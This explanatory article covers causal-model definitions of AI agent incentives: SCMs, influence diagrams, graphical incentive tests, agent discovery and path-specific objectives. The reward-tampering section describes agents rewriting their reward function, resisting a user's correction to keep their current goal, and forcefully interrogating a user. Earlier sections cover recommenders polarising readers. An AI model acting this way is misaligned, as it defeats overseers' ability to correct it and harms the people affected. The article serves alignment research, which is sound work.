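# Counterfactual definitions of harm, intent and incentives for AI agents

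## Causal models, counterfactuals and decision diagrams

Counterfactual definitions of harm, intent and incentives turn questions about an AI agent's conduct into calculations on a causal model, a mathematical description of what causes what. They belong to AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users would want. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to score well on an objective, such as a program that picks posts for a news feed, a model that predicts students' grades for an admissions office, or a medical system that recommends doses.

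Researchers in this field ask what an AI agent could gain by influencing some part of the world. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask whether an agent following its best policy would respond to a sensitive attribute such as race, or try to influence something its designers want it to leave alone, such as a reader's opinions. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) ask whether an agent's action caused harm, and how much. Others ask which outcomes were the agent's reasons for acting, and whether a capable agent must have a causal model at all. Answering most of these questions requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A log of the agent's behaviour records only what happened, so researchers need a model to work out the alternative.

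### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random background variable. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the background variables, which represent whatever the modeller left out and follow a probability distribution. No variable can be a direct or indirect cause of itself, so one can always compute causes before their effects.

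A setting assigns a value to every background variable, and this determines the values of all the other variables in the model. In a medical model, a setting represents a particular patient on a particular day, including all the unrecorded facts, such as their DNA, that affect how they respond to a drug. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings in which it occurs.

An intervention replaces the function that determines a variable and leaves the other functions unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function with a constant, so X takes the value x regardless of its causes. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function of the same inputs. Suppose a news feed picks posts based on the reader's age. Making it show everyone the football results is a hard intervention on the post, while giving it a different rule based on age is a soft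 one. Neither intervention changes how the reader reacts to a given post, so the model can predict the result of a change nobody has tried.

### Counterfactuals, and what experiments leave open

An intervention by itself gives a prediction about a fresh draw of the background variables: the next patient, the next reader. A counterfactual is about the same draw. It asks what would have happened to this patient, with everything in the background as it was, under another action. The calculation has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

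1. Infer the background variables from what happened. Discard every setting that conflicts with the observed facts and rescale the probabilities of the rest.
2. Change the action, by a hard intervention.
3. Recompute the outcome in each remaining setting and add up the probabilities.

If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the probability that the outcome would have been y′ under action a′ is therefore the probability of the settings that produce a and y and would also produce y′ under a′, divided by the probability of all the settings that produce a and y.

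A small example shows how much the answer depends on the model. Let A be an action, 0 or 1, and let E be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1 independently of A. In model 1, the outcome Y equals E, so the action has no effect on it. In model 2, Y equals A XOR E, which is 1 when A and E differ and 0 otherwise.

| Coin E | Action A | Y in model 1 | Y in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
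| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, Y is 1 half the time, whether A is forced to 0 or to 1. An experimenter who sees only A and Y therefore can't learn which model is true, however many trials they run.

Suppose that A was 1 and Y was 0. In model 1 the coin must have landed 0, and with A changed to 0 the outcome would still have been 0. In model 2 the coin must have landed 1, since 1 XOR 1 is 0, and with A changed to 0 the outcome would have been 1. If A is a treatment and Y is survival, the patient in model 1 would have died anyway, while the patient in model 2 died because of the treatment. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the same example, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as a bet on a coin toss. In one game the gambler wins by guessing correctly, and in the other the casino ignores the guess and pays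 out on heads. The average effect of the guess is zero in both games, but in the first a different guess would have changed the result every time.

Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain by counting why experiments can fail to identify a causal model. If a cause and its effect Y each take the value 0 or 1, only four functions can link them: Y copies the cause, reverses it, is always 0, or is always 1. A causal model assigns a probability to each function. These must sum to one, so three of them are free. Experiments supply only two numbers, the chance that Y = 0 when the cause is set to 0 and when it is set to 1. Model 1 is an even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", and model 2 is an even mixture of "copy" and "reverse". Both give a one-half chance of Y = 0 for either value of the cause, so these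 experiments cannot distinguish them.

With the right extra assumption, the experimental results can determine all four probabilities. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) mentions monotonicity, which here means that the action never changes Y from 1 to 0. "Reverse" then has a probability of zero, and the results determine the other three. But if Y is survival, monotonicity means that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived, and an investigator can hardly assume that when trying to find out whether the treatment did harm.

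Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, combines m independent pairs of this kind in one system. Each pair may follow either rule, so there are 2 to the power m possible models. They all agree on the result of every hard intervention on the visible variables, but no two agree on all counterfactuals. The result does not cover interventions on the background variables. This exclusion matters for software because someone who can rerun a simulated environment with the same random seed can keep the coin's outcome fixed, change the action and observe the counterfactual outcome, which a clinician cannot do with a patient.

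### Pearl's three levels of causal query

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually known as Pearl's causal hierarchy. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals:

- Association, P(y | x), is about what one observation tells us about another. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
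- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is about what happens if we act. What if the shop doubles the price?
- Counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), concern what Y would have been had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. What would Joe earn had he finished college, given that he left after two years and earns what he earns?

A model that answers questions at one level also answers those below it, and in general the reverse fails.

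*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a clinic example that can illustrate all three levels. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and over and treatment 1 to everyone else. The example leaves one number open, and we choose a convenient value for it, so that patients recover on treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4 and on treatment 1 only if they are younger than 0.3. In the clinic's records, with ages left out, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. If treatments were assigned at random, however, 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. The records are misleading because age affects both the choice of treatment and recovery, which statisticians call confounding. Everitt and colleagues and Richens and colleagues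 rule out confounding in their models by assuming that the background variables are independent.

The counterfactual question is whether treatment 0 would have cured a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. The patient's age must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have cured those below 0.4, so the probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. This number comes from knowing the functions, and neither the records nor the trial contains it.

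The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and three co-authors published in 2022, states that for almost all SCMs, answers at a lower level, such as experimental results, do not determine those at a higher level, such as counterfactuals. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones cannot be verified statistically. Anyone who computes a counterfactual from trial data therefore relies on something from outside the data, such as biological knowledge, engineering knowledge or a guess.

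The exceptions are wider than researchers used to think. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) build on a 2015 procedure that lets an agent sample directly from a counterfactual distribution, and they work out which other counterfactual quantities can be measured by physical experiments. The procedure records which action the agent was about to take and then overrules it at random, which shows how cases that were heading for one action fare under the other. But the question about the dead patient requires knowing the outcomes for one individual under both actions, and experiments can't determine that pair without further assumptions because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person.

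### Nested counterfactuals

Some questions about agents concern the route by which an action has its effect. A recommender may increase clicks because readers like the post or because the post changes them. Separating these routes requires a nested counterfactual, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under another action while the rest of the model runs under the actual action.

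Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with posts (D), the reader's opinion (O) and clicks (U), where the post affects clicks both directly and through opinion. In an invented example with one reader, so that the setting is fixed, D is 0 for an apolitical post and 1 for a political one. The political post polarises this reader (O = D), and clicks are U = 1 + D + 2O. The apolitical post gets 1 click. Under the ordinary counterfactual, the political post would have got 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 clicks. The nested counterfactual keeps the apolitical post but gives the reader the opinion that the political post would have produced, so there are 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 clicks.

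Two of the three clicks that the political post adds come from the change in the reader's opinion. This calculation uses U_{O_d}, which we compute by finding the opinion o that post d would produce in this setting, then finding U with the opinion set to o and everything else left alone. The definition of an incentive to influence a variable uses comparisons of this kind.

### From causal models to decision diagrams

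An SCM gives every variable a function, including the agent's action, so it leaves nothing for the agent to choose. It also doesn't mark what the agent is trying to achieve. A causal influence diagram (CID) adds the choice and the goal. It is a causal graph with three kinds of nodes: chance nodes for ordinary variables (Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes), decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what it tries to maximise. Authors usually draw decisions as rectangles and utilities as octagons. Utility nodes have no arrows out of them. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it decides. For example, the graph has an arrow from age to post if the recommender can see the reader's age, but not otherwise, however much age may matter for clicks.

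A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds to the diagram's arrows a function for every chance and utility node, a background variable for every node, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The decision node has no function because the agent chooses a policy for it, a rule that picks the decision from what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness of its own. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

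Once a policy fills the gap, every variable has a function again and the SCIM becomes an ordinary SCM. Interventions, three-step counterfactuals and nested counterfactuals then apply to it as described above. In the example of the posts, the policy "always political" gives 4 clicks, "always apolitical" gives 1, and a coin toss between them gives 2.5 on average. The optimal policy polarises the reader, although the objective does not include polarisation. Everitt and colleagues consider only a single decision, though it can be the choice of a whole strategy for a longer task. *Human Control* (2023) gives a version with several decisions and a separate rule for each.

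The same diagram can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Everitt and colleagues assume that the arrows show the real causal structure of the environment. Bareinboim and colleagues use a full SCM for the environment and a simpler causal model for the agent, and note that most of the literature implicitly assumes that the two match. But a recommender whose own model has no arrow from posts to opinions can still polarise its readers. The path by which it does so will appear in a diagram of the real world but not in a diagram of the agent's beliefs. Whether those readers are worse off depends on the real world, but whether the agent polarised them on purpose depends on what it believed, so a judgement about intention based on a diagram of the real world can be wrong even when every arrow in it is correct.

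### Origins

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson set them out in the early 1980s. The arrows in these diagrams did not have to represent causes. Heckerman (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a paper from the 1990s that went online much later, used the name "causal influence diagram" for a special class of diagrams that partly fixed this problem. Pearl meanwhile developed structural causal models, which account for interventions and counterfactuals. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined the two traditions in what he called a functional influence diagram, now known as a structural causal influence model (SCIM). The work on AI agents began with *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), and a preprint from the following year, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*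 (2020), introduced the term SCIM. Everitt and colleagues merged the material from both papers in 2021. They used the diagrams to predict what a machine will do once training has made it good at its objective, whereas Howard and Matheson had used them to help people make hard choices well.

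## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

Designers often know which parts of a system affect which before they know by how much. A university may be sure that a student's school affects their education and have no idea what the function looks like. Everitt and colleagues (2021) show how much one can learn about an agent's incentives from the arrows alone. They study four properties that a variable X can have:

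- X has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing X before it decides.
- X has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in X.
- X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves, on top of making its own decision.
- X has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision can change its utility by way of X.

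The exact definition of each property uses the functions and probabilities of a structural causal influence model (SCIM). Each property also has a graphical test that needs only the causal influence diagram (CID).

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to two invented systems. The first predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and their high school. Its diagram contains the chain race → high school → education → grade. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the real one. High school and gender have arrows into the decision because the program takes them as inputs. The example assumes that gender affects nothing else in the diagram.

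The second system is a fuller version of the recommender in the previous section. It picks posts using a model of the user's opinions, which reflects their original opinions. The posts and the original opinions shape the user's later opinions. The utility is clicks, which depend on the posts and the later opinions.

### Value of information and d-separation

A variable X has value of information if the highest expected utility the agent can achieve is greater when it sees X before deciding than when it doesn't, with the rest of the decision problem unchanged. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because the agent can't see the results of a decision before making it.

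Suppose half of the university's students come from one school and all get an A, while the other half come from a second school and all get a B. The program scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It always scores 1 if it is given the student's school and averages one half if it has no useful information, so knowing the school raises its average score by half a point.

The graphical test relies on d-separation, a rule for reading off a causal graph which variables carry information about which others. A path here is any route along the arrows, in either direction. Given a set of known variables, a path is blocked if either of these holds:

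- It passes through a known variable W in a chain (A → W → B) or a fork (A ← W → B).
- It contains a collider (A → W ← B), and neither W nor anything downstream of W is known.

If the known variables block every path between X and Y, they d-separate X from Y. Learning X then gives no further information about Y, whatever functions relate the variables.

The collider rule is the surprising one. For example, two fair coins are tossed, and a lamp lights if they differ. One coin alone gives no information about the other, but anyone who can also see the lamp can work out the second coin from the first. Observing the lamp opens the path between the coins.

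An observation is requisite if it can still carry information about the agent's utility once the decision and all the other observations are known. Graphically, this means that the decision and the other observations do not d-separate it from the utility nodes downstream of the decision. One can test whether X can have value of information by drawing an arrow from X to the decision, if there isn't one already, and checking whether X is requisite.

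High school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy is open. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first, gender → predicted grade → accuracy, is blocked because the predicted grade is known. The second is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it leaves the path open at that point, but high school is also known and blocks the path.

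Race is not worth knowing either, even with an added arrow into the decision, because it affects grades only through the school, which is already an input to the program. It would be worth knowing if the school were not an input.

### Response incentives

A variable can have value of information even if the agent has no way to use it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but no policy can depend on it. The paper introduces response incentives to identify the variables that affect the decision.

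A policy responds to X if, in some setting ε, forcing X to some value x would change the decision: D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent need not observe X, since a change in X may affect something the agent does observe.

The graphical test for a response incentive starts by deleting the arrow into the decision from every nonrequisite observation. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting graph the minimal reduction. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the minimal reduction still has a directed path from X to the decision, meaning a path that follows the arrows forwards.

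Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because the lecturer knows it and it matters for attendance. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their latest paper, but these have no response incentive because they are irrelevant. Student illness is relevant, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

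In the grade predictor, the minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender and keeps the one from high school. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive even though it has no value of information. An accurate predictor may treat an applicant differently because of race without seeing or inferring it.

This connects the test to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for any applicant, the chance of each decision would have been the same had the applicant's sensitive attribute been different. Carey and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has no response incentive.

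The absence of an incentive means that at least one optimal policy ignores gender, but other optimal policies may still respond to it. If students from one school are equally likely to get an A or a B, a program can predict A for the women and B for the men without losing any accuracy. The designers can have an equally accurate predictor that ignores gender, but they may have to specify that requirement.

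Hiding the school removes the response incentive on race, since no directed path from race to the prediction remains. It also makes the predictor less accurate whenever the school had value of information. The fix fails, however, if the program also sees the applicant's address, which depends on race but has no effect on schooling. The address is nonrequisite while the school is visible, but it becomes requisite once the university hides the school, because it is a clue to race and, through race, to the school. The response incentive on race then returns through the address.

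Some critics of counterfactual fairness would not call the original predictor unfair, because they think the definition rules out too much when race affects a decision only through a reasonable input. Carey and colleagues describe a stricter standard for finding an unfair incentive, which requires both a response incentive and value of information. In their example, a program estimates the risk of a car accident from marital status and address, and race affects address. Race has a response incentive but no value of information, because it adds nothing useful once the program has the address. Under the stricter standard, neither this program nor the grade predictor would have an unfair incentive. The same would be true of any system whose inputs include a good enough proxy for race, though such systems often prompt complaints of discrimination.

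### Value of control

A variable X has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing both its policy and the function that determines X than by choosing its policy alone. The agent may replace X's function with any other function of the same inputs (a soft intervention). X can have value of control exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

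The student's grade passes this test in the first system, because a predictor that could give every student the same grade would never make a mistake. In the recommender, every variable other than the decision passes, even the user's original opinions, which were fixed before the program chose anything.

Carey and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming for predicting behaviour. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no move that causes this. Value of control is still a useful warning about what an agent might do if it became more powerful. If the university's use of the predictions affected students' grades, the diagram would need an arrow from predicted grade to grade, and the predictor could gain by making its own predictions come true.

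### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can affect X and that this effect matters for its utility. The definition uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d} from the previous section, the utility if X took its value under decision d while the actual decision stood. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation pa_D and some alternative decision d such that

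E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D].

Statisticians who study mediation call this kind of difference a natural indirect effect, which is the part of an action's effect that passes through a given intermediate variable.

In the earlier one-reader example, where clicks equal 1 + D + 2O, the optimal policy shows the political post (D = 1), which polarises the reader (O = 1) and gets 4 clicks. If the reader saw the political post but had the opinion they would have had after the apolitical one (O = 0), clicks would fall to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive because the number of clicks differs between the two cases.

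X passes the graphical test if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the full recommender, posts → later opinions → clicks is such a path, so the user's later opinions can be a means to clicks. The original opinions fail the test because no arrow leads to them from the posts. Carey and colleagues suggest, for example, that if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, a program could raise its click rate by making its users more emotional. Designers can remove the path by rewarding the program for something other than actual clicks, as the next section explains.

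The table lists what the two diagrams allow. A dash marks variables downstream of the decision, which the agent can't observe in time.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
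| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Program's model of opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Later opinions | – | no | yes | yes |

The names have changed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used "observation incentive" for value of information and "intervention incentive" for value of control. Carey and colleagues then defined a "control incentive" with the same nested counterfactual and path test as the instrumental control incentive of 2021. Adding "instrumental" makes it clearer that the agent's influence must affect its utility. If the posts also reduce users' sleep and sleep has no effect on clicks, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on sleep, even though it may harm users a lot by reducing it.

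The definition also counts any difference between the two utilities, whichever is higher. Suppose the clicks in the example were 1 + 3D − O, so that polarised readers clicked less. The political post would still be best, with 3 clicks against 1, but it would get 4 if the reader's opinion stayed as it was. Opinion would therefore have an instrumental control incentive by the definition, even though polarisation reduces the program's clicks by one. The incentive alone doesn't show that the agent polarised the reader on purpose.

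### What the graphical tests prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a variable fails the test, it lacks the property in every SCIM with that diagram. Completeness means that if a variable passes, it has the property in at least one such SCIM, so no sound test that uses the diagram alone could rule out more variables.

The graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives is sound because, if no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. Giving X the value it would have had under another decision therefore leaves utility unchanged. The proof of completeness uses a diagram that has such a path. Each variable on the path after the decision copies the one before it, and all other variables are fixed at 0. The agent's best decision is 1, which gives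 a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The soundness proof for response incentives uses the fact that an agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once without losing utility. At least one optimal policy therefore uses only requisite observations. If X has no directed path to any requisite observation, that policy does not respond to X.

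A failed test is therefore much more informative than a passed one. If clicks were 1 + D + kO, the diagram would be the same for every nonzero k. With k = 2, two of the political post's four clicks depend on the change in opinion, while with k = 0.001 almost none of its clicks do, and the effect would be too small to worry a sensible designer. Anyone who wants to know whether an incentive is present, or how strong it is, has to estimate the functions.

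Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose that a user's mood affects clicks but their opinions don't. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but if inflammatory posts change both, it may still choose those posts for their effect on mood.

### Why the arrows must be causal

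Everitt and colleagues also show that a diagram can have all the right probabilities and still give the wrong incentives if its arrows don't run from cause to effect. In the grade predictor example, suppose there are two equally common racial groups and two schools, with 80% of the first group attending the first school and 80% of the second group attending the second. Then half the students attend each school, and 80% of those at the first school belong to the first group. An analyst who wrongly draws the arrow from high school to race can use these figures to reproduce every statistic in the records.

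But that diagram has no directed path from race to the prediction, so the analyst will conclude that race has no response incentive. Value of information is the same in both diagrams because it depends only on the statistical relationships between the variables, whereas response incentives depend on what would happen if race were different.

Experiments on the decision don't always show which model is true. In the one-reader example, a second model, in which clicks are 1 + 3D and opinion has no effect on them, predicts exactly the same results for both posts. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive in the original model but not in the second. Because the predictions are the same, a company couldn't tell which model is true by running trials of its posts. It would have to change the reader's opinion in some other way, or know something about how readers decide to click.

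Everitt, Fox and colleagues also conclude, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. Carey and colleagues cite a stronger argument by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

### Assumptions behind the tests

The tests of 2021 assume that the agent makes one decision, follows an optimal policy and faces a situation that the diagram describes correctly.

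A real recommender chooses posts many times a day. One can treat its whole strategy as a single decision, but then the tests can't show whether it picks one post in order to learn something useful for choosing the next.

Assuming the agent is optimal lets a designer judge a training scheme before using it to train a model, and without knowing how the model will work inside. However, the results apply only to agents good enough to find the best policy. A predictor trained on a few hundred students may respond to gender because of a chance pattern in the sample, even though gender has no response incentive. A weak recommender may never discover that polarising its users increases its reward. The predictions should become more accurate as agents become more capable, which is one reason the method appeals to people who worry about advanced AI.

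For instrumental control incentives, an unnecessary arrow in the diagram can only cause a false alarm, while a missing one can hide a real incentive, so a cautious analyst should include any arrow that might exist. This advice doesn't apply to arrows into the decision. For example, drawing an arrow from high school to the prediction makes race appear to have no value of information, which is wrong if the program can't see the school. The analyst also has to know which node is the decision, a problem discussed in the next section.

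### Several decisions and several agents

When an agent makes several decisions, an observation at one decision can be useful because it helps with a later one. For example, an agent may see a password in the morning but have no use for it until the evening, when it can no longer see it. Seeing the password has value if the agent can leave itself a note for the evening. A test for value of information therefore has to track every way information can pass from one decision to another.

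Researchers had proposed several such tests, but nobody had proved any of them complete until *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022). The paper shows that a test published by Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen in 2000 is complete, meaning that if the test does not rule out value of information for a variable in the environment, information about that variable has positive value in some model with that diagram. The proof uses two new tools: a way to transform one diagram into another while preserving its structure, and a collection of paths that tracks how information and control flow between decisions.

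The result covers soluble diagrams, in which one can find the best rule for each decision by working backward from the last, without knowing the rules for earlier decisions. The diagram for an agent that hides a key in the morning and forgets where by the evening is not soluble, because the best rule for looking depends on the rule for hiding, and vice versa.

Incentives are harder to analyze with several agents, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, which assign each decision and utility node to a particular agent. Later researchers added structural functions to create structural causal games, which can also be used to compute counterfactuals. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria,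 so anyone extending a definition that refers to "every optimal policy" has to choose which equilibria count.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend SCIMs in another direction. In their structural causal decision models, the available decisions can depend on what has already happened. For example, a consumer can't spend more than they have. Such limits can cause the incentive tests to miss an incentive. Suppose an agent gains from spending and has a spending limit that affects nothing else. Once we know how much it spent, the limit carries no further information about its utility, so the limit is nonrequisite and the test finds no response incentive. Yet under every optimal policy the agent spends up to the limit, so its spending changes when the limit changes. The tests of 2021 work only if the agent is free to make any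 decision in any situation.

The new models can also have inputs with no function or probability distribution of their own, which another model can supply. This lets researchers build a large model from parts and sometimes solve it part by part. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer lives for two periods, and only savings link the two periods. The consumer should spend everything in the second period. This gives the value of each level of savings, which is all one needs to find the best spending in the first period.

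For longer problems, Benthall and Lujan define a structural causal decision process, which repeats such a model over time and includes a variable for how much the agent values the future. They compare it with the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting on incomplete information. The standard model assumes that the agent forms its beliefs rationally from what it has seen. The structural causal decision process can represent how the agent forms its memories and the resources this takes, so an analyst can study an agent that does the best it can with limited memory. It has only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents to future work.

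## Finding the agent in a system and removing an unwanted incentive

The incentive tests in the previous section need a diagram that already marks the agent's decision and its utility. Marking them is easy for a program that picks posts, but many AI systems have several parts trained in different ways, and an engineer may not know which parts pursue goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out by experiment.

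### What counts as an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons.

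Whether something is an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a program whose policy no longer changes after training is generally not an agent by this definition, while the training process is. However, a language model seems to meet the definition without any retraining if it changes its plans when it is told in its instructions that a tool now works differently.

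### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The method uses a structural causal model (SCM) in which each ordinary variable has an extra variable, its mechanism, representing the rule that determines it. Changing a mechanism affects every run, so the agent can learn about the change and adapt its policy. The agent can't do this when an ordinary variable is forced to some value, because that affects a single run, after the policy is settled.

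The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change chooses left.

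The procedure has four steps:

1. Find out what responds to what. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable or mechanism, and see whether another one changes. The mouse's rule for choosing responds both to the slipperiness of the ice and to the usual location of the cheese.
2. Separate goals from means. Cut a variable off from its effects and see whether the agent still responds to changes in its mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location. Getting the cheese is therefore a utility.
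3. Check that the response has a purpose. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the cheese's location. It was responding for the sake of the result, so the choice is a decision.
4. Assign decisions and utilities that are linked in this way to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this produces the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has a decision that can affect its own utility, and its decisions and utilities form a group separate from those of other agents.
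- Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can replace the function of any variable with any other deterministic function of the same inputs.

The last assumption is realistic in a simulation, but no company can change at will how its users react to posts. For real systems, the procedure is often more useful as a thought experiment that helps an analyst draw the diagram.

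The first assumption fails for a robot that helps a person and shares the person's goal, so the procedure treats the two as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure's reliance on mechanism variables. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the model includes these variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues could reply that their definition of an agent is based on how the mouse would adapt, which a model without mechanism variables leaves out. The paper also objects that the procedure treats agency as a yes-or-no property, and proposes a continuous measure based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour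 by assuming it has a goal.

Labelling the wrong parts of a system as agents can hide an incentive. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored on its accuracy. An analyst might reasonably treat the critic as the agent and the actor as a mechanism. The graphical test then finds no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward, although the system as a whole tries to influence both. The procedure identifies the actor and critic as two agents with different goals, so the analyst knows that the single-agent test doesn't apply. A coarser diagram that treats them as one agent shows the incentive.

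### Reward tampering as a path in the diagram

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring it the most reward. A reward function, usually software, computes the reward from the state of the world. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent would gain by interfering with this function or the feedback that trains it.

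The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path action → state → reward. If its actions can also affect the reward function, the diagram has a second path, action → reward function → reward. The reward function then meets the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive, and tampering with it may earn the agent more reward.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, and is corrected when the agent passes a square that represents the user. Stepping on one of two other squares switches the reward for each rock between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for diamonds. A standard optimal agent sets both rewards to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

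One solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. It then has nothing to gain from a later function that gives higher rewards. But if it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid world, an agent that foresees this avoids the user and collects rocks. Another version plans as if it would keep its current goal for the whole task. It has no reason to resist the correction or to tamper, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

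A different solution rewards the agent using the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can't influence that function, but it may still gain by finding out what it is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that the agent could forcefully interrogate the user to find out.

These results rely on arrows being absent from the diagram. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

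### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general method for removing an instrumental control incentive. They call part of the world delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The market price of an asset can be another, since the law may forbid deliberate attempts to move it.

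The method has three steps:

1. Name the delicate variable, Z.
2. Choose a baseline action or policy and work out how Z would behave under it.
3. Score each action by the utility it would produce if Z behaved that way, while its effects through other variables stay as they are.

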